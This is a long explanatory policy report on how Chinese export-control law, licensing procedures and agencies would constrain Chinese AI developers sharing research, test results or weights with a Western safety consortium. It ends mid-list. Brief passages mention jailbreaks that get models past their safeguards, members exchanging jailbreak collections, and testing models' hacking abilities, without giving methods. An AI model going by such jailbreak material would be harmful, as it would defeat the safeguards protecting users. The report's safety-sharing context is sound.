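# Chinese state restrictions on foreign collaboration by AI firms and researchers

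## What a safety consortium asks of its members and who in China decides

China's government controls which technologies its companies may export, which data may leave the country and which foreign deals its companies may sign. Its export controls have covered some artificial intelligence (AI) technologies since 2020, and in October 2026 it proposed extending them to the largest AI models. Over the same period, several leading American AI companies began sharing information about the dangers of their models through a joint body. If the Western members of such a body admitted a Chinese company, would China's government let it take part?

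Taking part in a safety consortium can mean sending an engineer to a workshop or sending a rival the files of an unreleased model. The second is a much bigger step, and different Chinese agencies regulate each under different rules.

### Seven activities

A safety consortium is a standing group of AI developers and institutes that share safety research, test results or model access under agreed rules. Such a group could ask a member to do any of the following:

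1. Attend meetings, often abroad.
2. Exchange research methods, for example how it tests a model for a dangerous ability or trains it to refuse a request.
3. Exchange test results and incident reports: what its models turned out to be able to do, which attacks got past their safeguards, what went wrong in use.
4. Give testers API access. Through an application programming interface (API), outsiders query a model over the internet while the model itself stays with the developer.
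5. Hand over model weights or training details. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.
6. Lend staff to the consortium or to another member.
7. Join a foreign legal body, with the fees and contracts that come with it.

The closest thing to a safety consortium among companies is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For a Chinese company, joining would mean joining a foreign legal body. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations. Members' representatives sit on its operating board, and members' fees fund its work. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*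 page also listed requirements that members take part in workshops, commit money for at least three years, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their models' risks, and show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and acting autonomously. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols through channels meant to protect trade secrets and comply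 with antitrust law.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in a May 2026 brief that developers may also share such information with governments, informally and by mutual agreement. Chinese officials would have to ask whether a warning that a Chinese firm gave to its American rivals could reach American agencies.

Testers get access mainly through a government body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI as companies that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main model-testing office, evaluate their advanced models. These arrangements are voluntary. As an example of shared methods, the analysis reports that Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency built filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and that other developers receive the method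 through the FMF.

Neither the FMF's entry criteria nor its information-sharing agreement mentions weights or lent staff. A consortium that wanted to check its members' claims closely might ask for both, so they belong on the list. But as far as the public record shows, a Chinese company that could never hand over its weights could still meet the requirements the FMF sets for its American members.

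Technical standing would not necessarily keep a Chinese developer out of the FMF either. For membership, the FMF counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer some months behind the leaders can qualify. The FMF also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It has not said which ones, and the plan is not evidence that it intends to include Chinese companies.

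### The developers and the authorities over them

A consortium would want only a few Chinese developers: DeepSeek, which became known worldwide with its R1 model in early 2025; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which created TikTok; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai; and MiniMax, which also releases models for use overseas. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max at more than two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

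No single agency decides whether such a company may join an international body. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export licensing. With the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), it issues the official catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM therefore decides first whether companies may share weights, training details and perhaps some research methods, but its decision may not be final. Asia Society describes MOFCOM's autonomy as limited and says higher-ranking bodies can step in on sensitive cases that the ministry has started or is managing.

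MOST has less direct power over companies. It funds research and advises the leadership on science, and since 2023 it has served as the office of a Communist Party commission on science and technology.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees data leaving the country, so test results or incident reports that contain user data could fall under its authority. It also wrote most of China's binding AI rules and runs the filing system that public generative AI services must clear, so every developer with a consumer product depends on it. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which maps this bureaucracy for American negotiators, the policy researcher Matt Sheehan notes that the CAC is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. He also regards it as a mostly domestic body with little experience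 discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

The role of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is less clear. After the debut of ChatGPT, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Beijing never made this role public, and Sheehan says it remains unclear how the coordination works or how effective it is. Asia Society cites the NDRC's part in cases where AI firms tried to restructure overseas, and infers that the agency is gaining influence over matters that involve technology, capital and national security together. A plan to join a foreign legal body might well attract its attention.

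The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI and many technical standards, and its institutes test and certify systems. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security is the foreign intelligence service and, according to Sheehan, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. A consortium whose members exchange newly found flaws would be sharing material that this ministry already handles. Officials also reportedly require some leading AI staff to get permission before each trip abroad, which could affect a consortium's meetings and staff secondments.

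The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China in AI talks, but Asia Society finds that it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies above it. A Chinese diplomat's assurance that a company may join a consortium would therefore do little to settle whether it can. The system is also slow. In 2024, China wanted to join a new international network of government AI safety institutes and needed an institute of its own to be considered. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed for months over who would own it. They ended up with an association of existing organisations.

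### Beijing's reasons

MOFCOM's spokesperson gave the official reasons for the limits on 16 October 2026, the day that MOFCOM and MOST published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The full answers are in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The spokesperson cited national security first, saying that AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and could also endanger other countries if non-state groups obtained it. In the English version that Chan quoted, the aims include "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control".

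Keeping core technology at home is a separate motive, and state media were blunter about it than the ministry. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited analysts who want to prevent the outflow of core technologies and quoted Cui Fan, a trade scholar, on stopping others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise mentioned protecting core technologies alongside national security.

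These motives have different consequences for a safety consortium. A government that fears misuse and loss of control has some reason to welcome an exchange of warnings, and the spokesperson said that China wants to work with other countries on those risks. Protecting a technical asset is instead a reason to block the export of model weights and methods. Even the fear of misuse can count against sharing. The draft list would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, and FMF members exchange information about models' hacking abilities. Telling another company that a model can find such flaws doesn't give it the technique, but a detailed test report could come close to doing so.

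The rivalry with Washington underlies both motives. The spokesperson denied that the revision targets any country, but the events around it give reason to doubt that. US controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Chan reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models, a restriction it later lifted. In July, American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies after accusations that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models. MOFCOM responded in a public statement, which CSET translated under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

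AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that in September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. MOFCOM also offered near-automatic licences for some exports that serve joint research with overseas resources or work on international standards, and a consortium might qualify on one of those grounds. It promised still more help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, but a group run from the United States would not have that advantage.

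### From statute to unwritten instruction

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of rules: general statutes, narrower administrative measures and technical standards. The national legislature passes the statutes, which include the Data Security Law and the Foreign Trade Law. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law authorizes MOFCOM and other departments to draw up the catalogue.

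Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes. Two from 2026 affect AI companies: Order No. 837 on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, and Order No. 841 on exit and entry, in force since 15 September. Ministries and the CAC issue measures, which rank one level lower and include most rules specific to AI. Standards supply the technical detail. Only mandatory standards are binding, but regulators often refer to recommended ones when they judge whether a company has complied.

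A measure normally appears first as a draft for public comment, which has no legal force. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that the CAC alone published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, four agencies signed the final text on 31 December, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The next set of rules, on synthetic media, took effect almost a year after the draft was published. Party leaders set the general direction, but mid-level officials, academics and companies do much to shape the text, so a draft can change before it is final.

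The October list does not fit this scheme neatly. As a draft it prohibits nothing, but the announcement that contained it immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies before they take place. This duty lasts until the final list comes into force. It also covers exports already under way, and MOFCOM may add further cases that need registering.

Officials also give firms and individuals unwritten instructions, which have no legal rank. These can constrain a firm as much as a statute does, because the firm will need approvals from the same officials later. A developer has to clear the CAC's filing system to launch a public service, and it may need a licence from MOFCOM to deploy a model abroad. Because an instruction given by phone has no published limits for a lawyer to test, a cautious company will probably read it broadly.

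Evidence of such instructions is scarce. The nearest public case is from July 2026, when Reuters reported, according to AsiaOne, that authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The research firm Trivium China identified MOFCOM as the ministry in the reported talks. These may have been ordinary consultation rather than instructions, since MOFCOM said in October that it had listened to leading companies before publishing the draft. Still, the talks seem to have covered overseas access in general, whereas the October draft leaves API access outside the controls. Until the draft appeared three months later, companies had no text to consult on whether foreigners could keep using their newest models.

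### Three senses of "could join"

Because what the law allows can differ in this way from what officials want, the claim that a Chinese developer "could join" a safety consortium is ambiguous. It may mean that joining is legal, either because no rule in force forbids the activity or because a licence is available. This has to be checked for each of the seven activities, and the law may well allow attending meetings but not sharing weights.

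It may also mean that officials would permit it, and what they have done in similar cases is better evidence of that than the texts alone. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the registration duty began, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. So officials can move quickly when they approve of an export. The case is weaker evidence about a consortium, because an open release wins Chinese models users worldwide, while a consortium would give a Chinese company's confidential findings to a handful of its American competitors.

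Finally, it may mean that the company would choose to join. It would learn about attacks that other developers had already seen, which is useful to anyone who runs a public AI service. But it would also pay fees for years and show its weak points to rivals whose government has threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. Some companies might decide that the benefits are too small. Others might stay out without asking officials, because they guess that officials would disapprove. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which reason had kept a company out.

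## Technology export: the catalogue, the licence and the 2020 AI additions

Chinese trade law treats training methods, testing techniques and model weights as technology. Whether a Chinese developer needs a licence to share them with a safety consortium depends on whether the sharing counts as an "export" and whether the technology is in the catalogue. The definition of export is broad. MOFCOM and MOST added a few short AI entries to the catalogue in 2020, and people disagree about how broadly officials could interpret them.

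### What counts as an export

The Foreign Trade Law doesn't define technology export. *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old law with the revision in force since 1 March 2026. In both versions, Article 2 treats technology, goods and services as the three kinds of foreign trade. Under Article 16 of the revised law, technology may be exported freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise.

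Article 2 of the Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration defines technology export as transferring technology from inside China to outside "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation", in the English version published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Such transfers include assigning or licensing patents, handing over technical secrets, providing technical services and transferring technology "by other means". The State Council issued the regulations in 2001 and last amended them in November 2020.

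This definition does not require payment. The list of examples includes technical services but not joint research. However, "economic and technical cooperation" is a separate route from trade and investment, and two organisations working together on a technical problem would seem to be a plain case. MOFCOM appears to agree. The near-automatic licences in its October 2026 draft, which Xinhua reported, extend to joint research and standards work, and the ministry would have no reason to speed up licences for activities it did not regard as exports.

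Lawyers have interpreted the definition just as broadly. Ren, Huo and colleagues (2020), in *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue*, advise that the rules apply whether the technology is the main subject of a deal or incidental to it, and whether the person transferring it is Chinese or foreign. They also apply between a parent company and its subsidiary. A developer therefore couldn't avoid them by sending a method to its Singapore office and having that office deal with the consortium.

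The procedures seem designed for commercial deals and fit unpaid cooperation less well. Licences and registrations are tied to a contract, and the fines in the Regulations are multiples of the illegal gains. A lawyer could argue that researchers who talk informally, with no contract and no money, fall outside the scheme. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the procedures rather than the definition, and a company that relied on it would be taking a risk with the ministry that issues its licences.

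### The three classes and the licence

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need an export licence. Unlisted technologies can be exported freely, but this can change quickly because Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict or prohibit them. The permitted grounds for restricting exports begin with national security, and the revised law added a final catch-all for other needs.

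An exporter of free technology must still register the contract, which the authority has three working days to process. The contract is valid even if it is not registered. Wei's comparison shows that the revised law added a penalty for failing to register. The exporter first receives a warning, then a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) if it refuses to correct the omission.

For a restricted technology, the Regulations and MOFCOM and MOST's 2009 licensing Measures set out this sequence:

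1. If the technology is a state secret, the exporter first obtains approval from the secrecy authorities.
2. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province. That department reviews the trade side, the provincial science and technology department has experts review the technology, and the commerce department decides within 30 working days.
3. If the answer is yes, the exporter receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Until then, nobody may hold "substantive negotiations" with the foreign side or make a legally binding commitment to export.
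4. The exporter negotiates and signs the contract.
5. The exporter applies for the licence itself, submitting the letter of intent, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical materials and proof of both parties' legal status. The department checks that the contract is genuine and decides within 15 working days. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence.

The official steps can therefore take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, on top of any secrecy review and the negotiation. If the exporter later wants to change what it exports, it goes through the procedure again.

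The Regulations assign the decision to MOFCOM, but the Measures assign it to the provinces, with MOFCOM and MOST supervising. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both based in Hangzhou, would apply in Zhejiang, while ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu would apply in Beijing. A provincial office seems very unlikely to decide alone on a request to share a leading model's technology with American rivals.

The officials' criteria don't suit a consortium either. In the trade review, officials check whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policy, promotes exports and respects the country's international commitments. In the technical review, they check whether it endangers national security, serves science policy and helps to sell Chinese equipment and high-tech products. Neither review covers whether sharing the technology would make anyone safer. An applicant could cite science policy or China's international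 commitments, but would be applying through a process designed for sales.

The order of steps matters more to a consortium than the waiting time. If a membership agreement obliged members to share restricted methods, a Chinese company would legally need permission before signing it. The company might need permission even before discussing its contribution in detail, since such talks could count as substantive negotiation, a term that the Measures leave undefined. The simplest solution would be an agreement that obliges members to share only what their own law lets them share freely. Licensing is too slow for urgent warnings, because members would want the details of a new attack within days.

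Exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. In less serious cases, officials can punish the exporter under the Customs Law, or MOFCOM can warn it, confiscate its gains, fine it one to five times their value and cancel its right to trade abroad. An exporter that exceeds its licence faces a fine of up to three times its gains.

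Because this fine is a multiple of the offender's gains, it would be zero for an unpaid exchange and would not deter one. The Foreign Trade Law has a fallback fine for cases that other laws and regulations don't cover, and the 2025 revision raised its maximum from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan where the gains are small or absent. It is unclear whether the fallback applies when the Regulations provide a fine that comes to zero. MOFCOM can also bar an offender from the relevant trade for one to three years, regardless of gains. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), Order No. 841 lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country over an export violation that may endanger industrial or technological security.

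### The August 2020 revision

MOFCOM and MOST revised the catalogue on 28 August 2020, for the first time since 2008, and the changes took effect the same day. Announcement No. 38 lists 53 changes. The ministries deleted four prohibited entries and five restricted ones, added 23 restricted entries and revised 21 entries across the two lists. Most of the changes had nothing to do with AI. The new entries covered subjects such as cashmere goats, wind tunnels and oil-drilling equipment.

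The additions that mention AI or depend on it are in change 45. As Baker McKenzie's *China Amends Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* points out, they came in through an older entry, "information processing technologies", to which the ministries added five items. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020) gives the English wording, shortened here:

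| Item | Technology | Examples in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Speech synthesis | Designing and labelling collections of recordings; analysing speech signals and text; statistical models of speech |
| 18 | AI interactive interfaces | Speech recognition; microphone arrays; voice wake-up; "interactive understanding technology" |
| 19 | Speech evaluation | Automatic scoring of reading aloud and of spoken answers; detecting pronunciation errors |
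| 20 | Intelligent grading | Recognising printed and handwritten text in scans and photos; correcting Chinese and English exams |
| 21 | Personalised recommendation based on data analysis | None |

All five are restricted rather than prohibited. None has a threshold, such as a model size or an accuracy score, to separate advanced from ordinary technology. The lists of examples for items 17 to 20 end in "etc.", and item 21 has no examples.

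The same announcement added entries on computer security, which matter at least as much to a safety consortium. Change 47 restricts technology for capturing and analysing unknown attacks, detecting advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusions by skilled attackers) and producing threat intelligence. Change 49 restricts technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, writing and implanting malicious code, and tracing attacks to their source. The ministries wrote these entries two years before ChatGPT and gave no sign that they had language models in mind. But models can now do much of this work, and safety testers try to measure how well they do it.

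### TikTok

ByteDance was the first company affected by the AI additions. In August 2020 President Trump had ordered it to sell TikTok's American business, and American companies were negotiating to buy it, in large part for the algorithm that chooses each user's next video. The day after the ministries published the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, the trade scholar who also commented on the 2026 draft, saying that items 18 and 21 "may involve" ByteDance's technology. The law firm Pillsbury concluded in *China Tightens Technology Export Control Rules* that ByteDance might need approval if the sale included algorithms covered by the catalogue.

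A MOFCOM spokesman said that the revision was routine and targeted no specific company (Zhong 2020, *'No bias in tech export curbs'*). CSET's translator thought that Xinhua's article pointed towards blocking the sale, but that quoting an academic rather than an official left the leadership free to approve it. Given the timing, the recommendation item was probably not just routine. However, a revision twelve years in the making may well have been under way already, and most of its 53 changes may have been unrelated to ByteDance.

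The sale stalled that autumn, partly because of the export rule, but also because American courts blocked the ban that was pressing ByteDance to sell and Trump then lost the election. When Washington renewed the pressure, MOFCOM said in March 2023 that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and need Chinese approval. Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to give up control of the American business or face a ban. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, Chinese officials described an outline deal that included licensing the algorithm, and said they would review the technology export under Chinese law.

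The deal closed in January 2026. A new joint venture with mostly American investors took over responsibility for the US app's data and recommendations, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. ByteDance licensed the recommendation algorithm rather than selling it, and the venture retrains it on American users' data.

A short catalogue item that set no threshold and named no company thus gave Beijing a say over a deal between private companies for more than five years. Beijing didn't need to publish a refusal, because buyers knew that approval was uncertain. The restriction did prove negotiable, however. Licensing also counts as technology export, and Beijing allowed a valuable algorithm to be licensed to a venture under American control. It did so as part of a bargain with the US government, and a consortium's request to discuss a training method is unlikely to prompt a similar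 bargain.

### Later changes to the catalogue

A draft revision of December 2022 proposed deleting 32 entries from the catalogue, changing 36 and adding seven. The final version, Announcement No. 57 of 21 December 2023, replaced the whole catalogue and repealed the 2020 announcement, so a company that needs a licence today applies under the 2023 text. The recommendation item, or something close to it, seems to have survived, since Chinese officials were still treating the TikTok deal as a technology export in 2025. The next change aimed at AI is the draft of October 2026, which would add large models and agents to the catalogue and has already introduced the registration duty.

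### The Export Control Law is a separate regime

China has a second set of export rules, which is easy to confuse with the first because of its name. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers military and nuclear items, dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), and other goods, technologies and services connected with national security or with preventing the spread of weapons. According to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, the catalogue deals with technology in general, while the Export Control Law is mainly about security. The catalogue announcements of 2020 and 2023 both place dual-use technology under the export control system, so in principle a given technology falls under one regime or the other.

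The two regimes treat technology shared with foreigners inside China differently. Under the Regulations, technology must move from inside China to outside to count as an export. Article 2 of the Export Control Law also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organisations or individuals, and this part does not mention a border. On this wording, a Chinese engineer who explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a Beijing meeting room is exporting it. American law has a similar "deemed export" rule.

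MOFCOM has applied the law this way to rare-earth technology, which it put under export control in October 2025 through Announcement No. 62. Exporters who give the technology to foreigners inside China use a form attached to the notice. On it they report the recipient's passport, nationality, CV and any military ties, and the means of transmission, with face-to-face and telephone conversations among the options. The form also covers the funding sources of non-profit recipients, so a body like the Frontier Model Forum would have to disclose its own.

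The same notice required a licence even for items not on the ministry's control list if the exporter knew that they would materially help rare-earth production abroad. Within weeks, during a trade truce with Washington, MOFCOM suspended the notice for a year. The notice still indicates how far the ministry thinks the law can reach.

Ordinary AI safety research is unlikely to fall under the Export Control Law unless MOFCOM lists the technology. Work on biological weapons or military hacking is more likely to be covered. For other work, a consortium could reduce its legal risk by meeting in China, because describing a catalogue technology to a foreign visitor in the country is not, on a plain reading, a transfer abroad. However, the visitor takes the knowledge home, and officials might treat that as a transfer "by other means".

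### Two test cases

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou joins a consortium video call and explains an unpublished method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the text of the Regulations, this is a technology export, because the engineer is transferring a technical secret from China to listeners abroad and the consortium is a form of technical cooperation. This is true even if nobody pays for the method or sends a file.

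If the method is classed as free to export, the company only has to register any contract, and the penalty for forgetting is mild. If it is classed as restricted, the company needed a letter of intent before any substantive negotiation and a licence before the call. The company therefore has to settle the classification first, and the 2020 items give it little help. A refusal method for a text chatbot has nothing to do with microphones or exam grading, but a chatbot is an AI interactive interface in the everyday sense, and its refusals depend on understanding what the user wants. Item 18 is better read as covering voice assistants, because most of its examples concern speech, but officials could read it to include text chatbots without straining the words much.

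If the engineer discusses only a paper that the company has already published, the discussion is probably not an export. The Regulations contain no general exemption for public information, and licensing a patent abroad is an export even though patents are public, because the licence transfers a right to use the invention. But discussing a published paper transfers no such right, and it reveals no secret because foreigners can already read the paper. MOFCOM's explanation of the October 2026 draft supports this reading for AI, since the ministry plans to exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

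The protection covers only what is in the paper. If a listener asks which settings made the method work, or what the team tried that failed, the answer may reveal a technical secret that the paper did not. Useful research calls consist largely of such questions. Publishing a secret method for the first time could also be an export, because it makes the method available abroad. A company that wants to share a method by publishing it therefore has to check the catalogue first.

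### How much the 2020 entries affect safety research

One reading is that the 2020 additions barely affect AI safety research. The five AI items describe commercial products for speech, education and recommendation. None mentions testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse requests or studying its internal workings. The revision also relaxed some controls, as Beijing Review's *Relaxing control over technology exports* emphasised at the time, and deleted an entry for firewall software. Chinese developers' conduct supports this reading. After 2020 they published detailed papers and released the weights of leading language models for anyone to download, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought item 18 covered every chatbot.

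The other reading is that vague entries discourage exchanges they don't clearly forbid. In 2020 the trade publication Slator's *China Bans Export of Certain Language Technologies* described the language items as "seemingly broad". Ren and colleagues advised companies with unfinished deals in the newly restricted technologies to suspend them and apply for licences, and companies in doubt to consult professionals or the authorities. A company will take that trouble for a large sale, but cancelling is easier when the exchange is a research call that earns nothing. MOFCOM published guidelines for companies in October 2021 explaining the terms and the procedure, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Guidelines on Enterprises Technology Import & Export* (2021), but an engineer can't determine from general guidelines whether a particular method is restricted.

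The evidence for deterrence is mostly legal advice and the TikTok case, and that case concerned the forced sale of one of the world's most valuable apps. The open releases are better evidence of what developers believed, but they show only that companies felt free to publish, which the government encourages. They don't show that those companies would have felt free to share unpublished findings with American competitors.

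The first reading of the 2020 items is probably right for most safety methods, but it is much weaker for cybersecurity. The prompts, tools and training that made a model good at finding software flaws might well count as vulnerability discovery technology under change 49, although a report that the model found a flaw in a browser doesn't transfer any of that technology. A method for spotting hackers who misuse a model looks like the attack detection in change 47. Under the 2020 entries, a Chinese company could probably have shared bare warnings like those Frontier Model Forum members exchange, but it would have needed legal advice before explaining how it found the flaws.

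## The October 2026 draft controls on AI models and agents

It is unclear whether the catalogue's 2020 items on speech and recommendation apply to chatbots. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and MOST proposed clearer entries in Announcement No. 48, which covers large models and AI agents by name. Most of the proposed entries set numerical thresholds, and the models that a safety consortium would most want to examine exceed them. Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need a licence to hand over the weights of such a model, unless it had already published them.

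### A draft list and a duty already in force

The official text, which 商务部 (2026) (MOFCOM's Chinese name) published on its website, has two parts, and only one of them is a draft.

The draft part lists 40 technologies that the ministries want to add to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The public had until 15 November to comment on the choice of technologies, the thresholds and the simplified procedures.

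The other part is the duty to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This duty has applied since the day of the announcement and ends when the revised catalogue takes effect.

The announcement sets no date for finalizing the draft. The ministries took a year to finalize their December 2022 draft, but only about six months for a smaller revision on battery technology, proposed in January 2025 and adopted that July. Trade talks could also affect the new draft, as they did the rare-earth rules in 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, describes the list partly as a bargaining chip for China in international talks on AI governance. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might retaliate with its own restrictions.

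### Which models and agents the draft covers

The technical detail is in an annex to the announcement. The AI entries fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. A consortium would have little reason to ask for cluster technology, such as the know-how for linking 10,000 or more AI chips. The entries on models and agents matter much more, and 荣 reports them as follows:

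| Technology | Proposed class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models that provide a service after training on China's core data | Prohibited | No size threshold reported |
| Models that provide a service after training on China's important data | Restricted | No size threshold reported |
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | Any one of: 10^26 operations of computation; 2 trillion parameters; a global top-ten ranking for capability |
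| Agents used only or mainly in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Performance at the level set for restricted agents |
| General agent technology | Restricted | Any one of three thresholds, for planning, for teams of agents and for using tools |
| Agents for fast-changing situations | Restricted | Three thresholds together, for complexity, speed and play against humans |

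Chinese law classifies data as "important" or "core" if a leak could harm national security or the public interest, with stricter rules for core data. Because these two entries depend on the training data, a small model trained on sensitive government records could be prohibited even if a far larger one trained on web text is not. A foreign partner couldn't tell the difference by using the models, so it would have to rely on the developer, which would need to know exactly what was in its training data.

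The entry on core technology matters most for general-purpose chatbots. It reportedly covers a model's weights, checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code and training know-how.

The top-ten ranking is the least precise of the three thresholds because 荣 does not specify which ranking would count. Positions also change with every major release, and a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking. But this threshold stops a developer from avoiding the controls by keeping its model just under two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion, and 荣 still places it in the global top ten.

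### A worked example

The thresholds for computation and size can give opposite answers for the same model. Many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts": they contain many sub-networks and send each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

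The six is the sum of about two operations per active parameter to run a token through the model, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust those parameters afterwards.

Suppose that a model has 2.5 trillion parameters, that 60 billion of them are active for each token, and that its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

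That is about a seventh of the 10^26 threshold for computation. With the same number of active parameters, the developer would have needed to train the model on about 280 trillion tokens to reach it. But the model's core technology would still be restricted, because the model has more than two trillion parameters and meeting one threshold is enough.

A model can also be restricted for its computation alone. Training a model with 500 billion parameters, all active, on the same 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That would be enough to restrict it, although it is only a quarter of the size that the other threshold requires.

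Chinese developers are more likely to build mixture-of-experts models, because these make better use of the limited computing power available to them under US chip controls. The size threshold will therefore probably cover more Chinese models than the computation threshold.

This assumes that officials count all of a model's parameters. If they counted only the active ones, the model in the example would be far below two trillion. 荣 clearly counts the total, and lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, as above the threshold. It is less clear what officials would count as computation. The formula covers the main training run but leaves out failed runs and the reinforcement learning that often follows, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks. A developer just below 10^26 would need to know whether to include these.

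### Agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, usually by calling on other software. General agent technology would be restricted if it meets any one of these thresholds in 荣's account:

- Planning: the agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the task and 90 percent success on the subtasks.
- Teams: at least 60 agents can work together at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85 percent consistency.
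- Tools: the agent can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeeds 90 percent of the time when it has to combine three or more.

The planning threshold may be easier to meet than it looks. If an agent succeeds at each subtask 90 percent of the time, and failures are independent, it completes 20 subtasks without an error only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). So an agent that usually fails at some point in a long task could still qualify. The percentages also depend heavily on the tasks. An agent might score 95 percent on office errands and 50 percent on hard programming problems, and Rong does not name a standard set of tasks to test agents on. He expects the entry could affect work agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there.

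The other restricted entry is for agents that make rapid decisions, which 荣 associates with military uses. It covers agents that plan 20 steps deep or run with at least nine others, respond within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat 90 percent of humans on standard game benchmarks. Systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play video games might qualify, though the games themselves could still be exported.

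A consortium's work could fall under the general entry by accident. To test how well a model acts on its own, testers put it inside a program that gives it tools and divides up its work. A Chinese member that contributed its own unpublished program might be exporting restricted agent technology, even if the model inside was small. Using an already published program would avoid the problem.

### What companies must register now

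The thresholds already have practical effects, because the registration duty covers the technologies on the draft list. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on it, although they can ask the ministries for advice. 商务部 lists four situations in which they must register:

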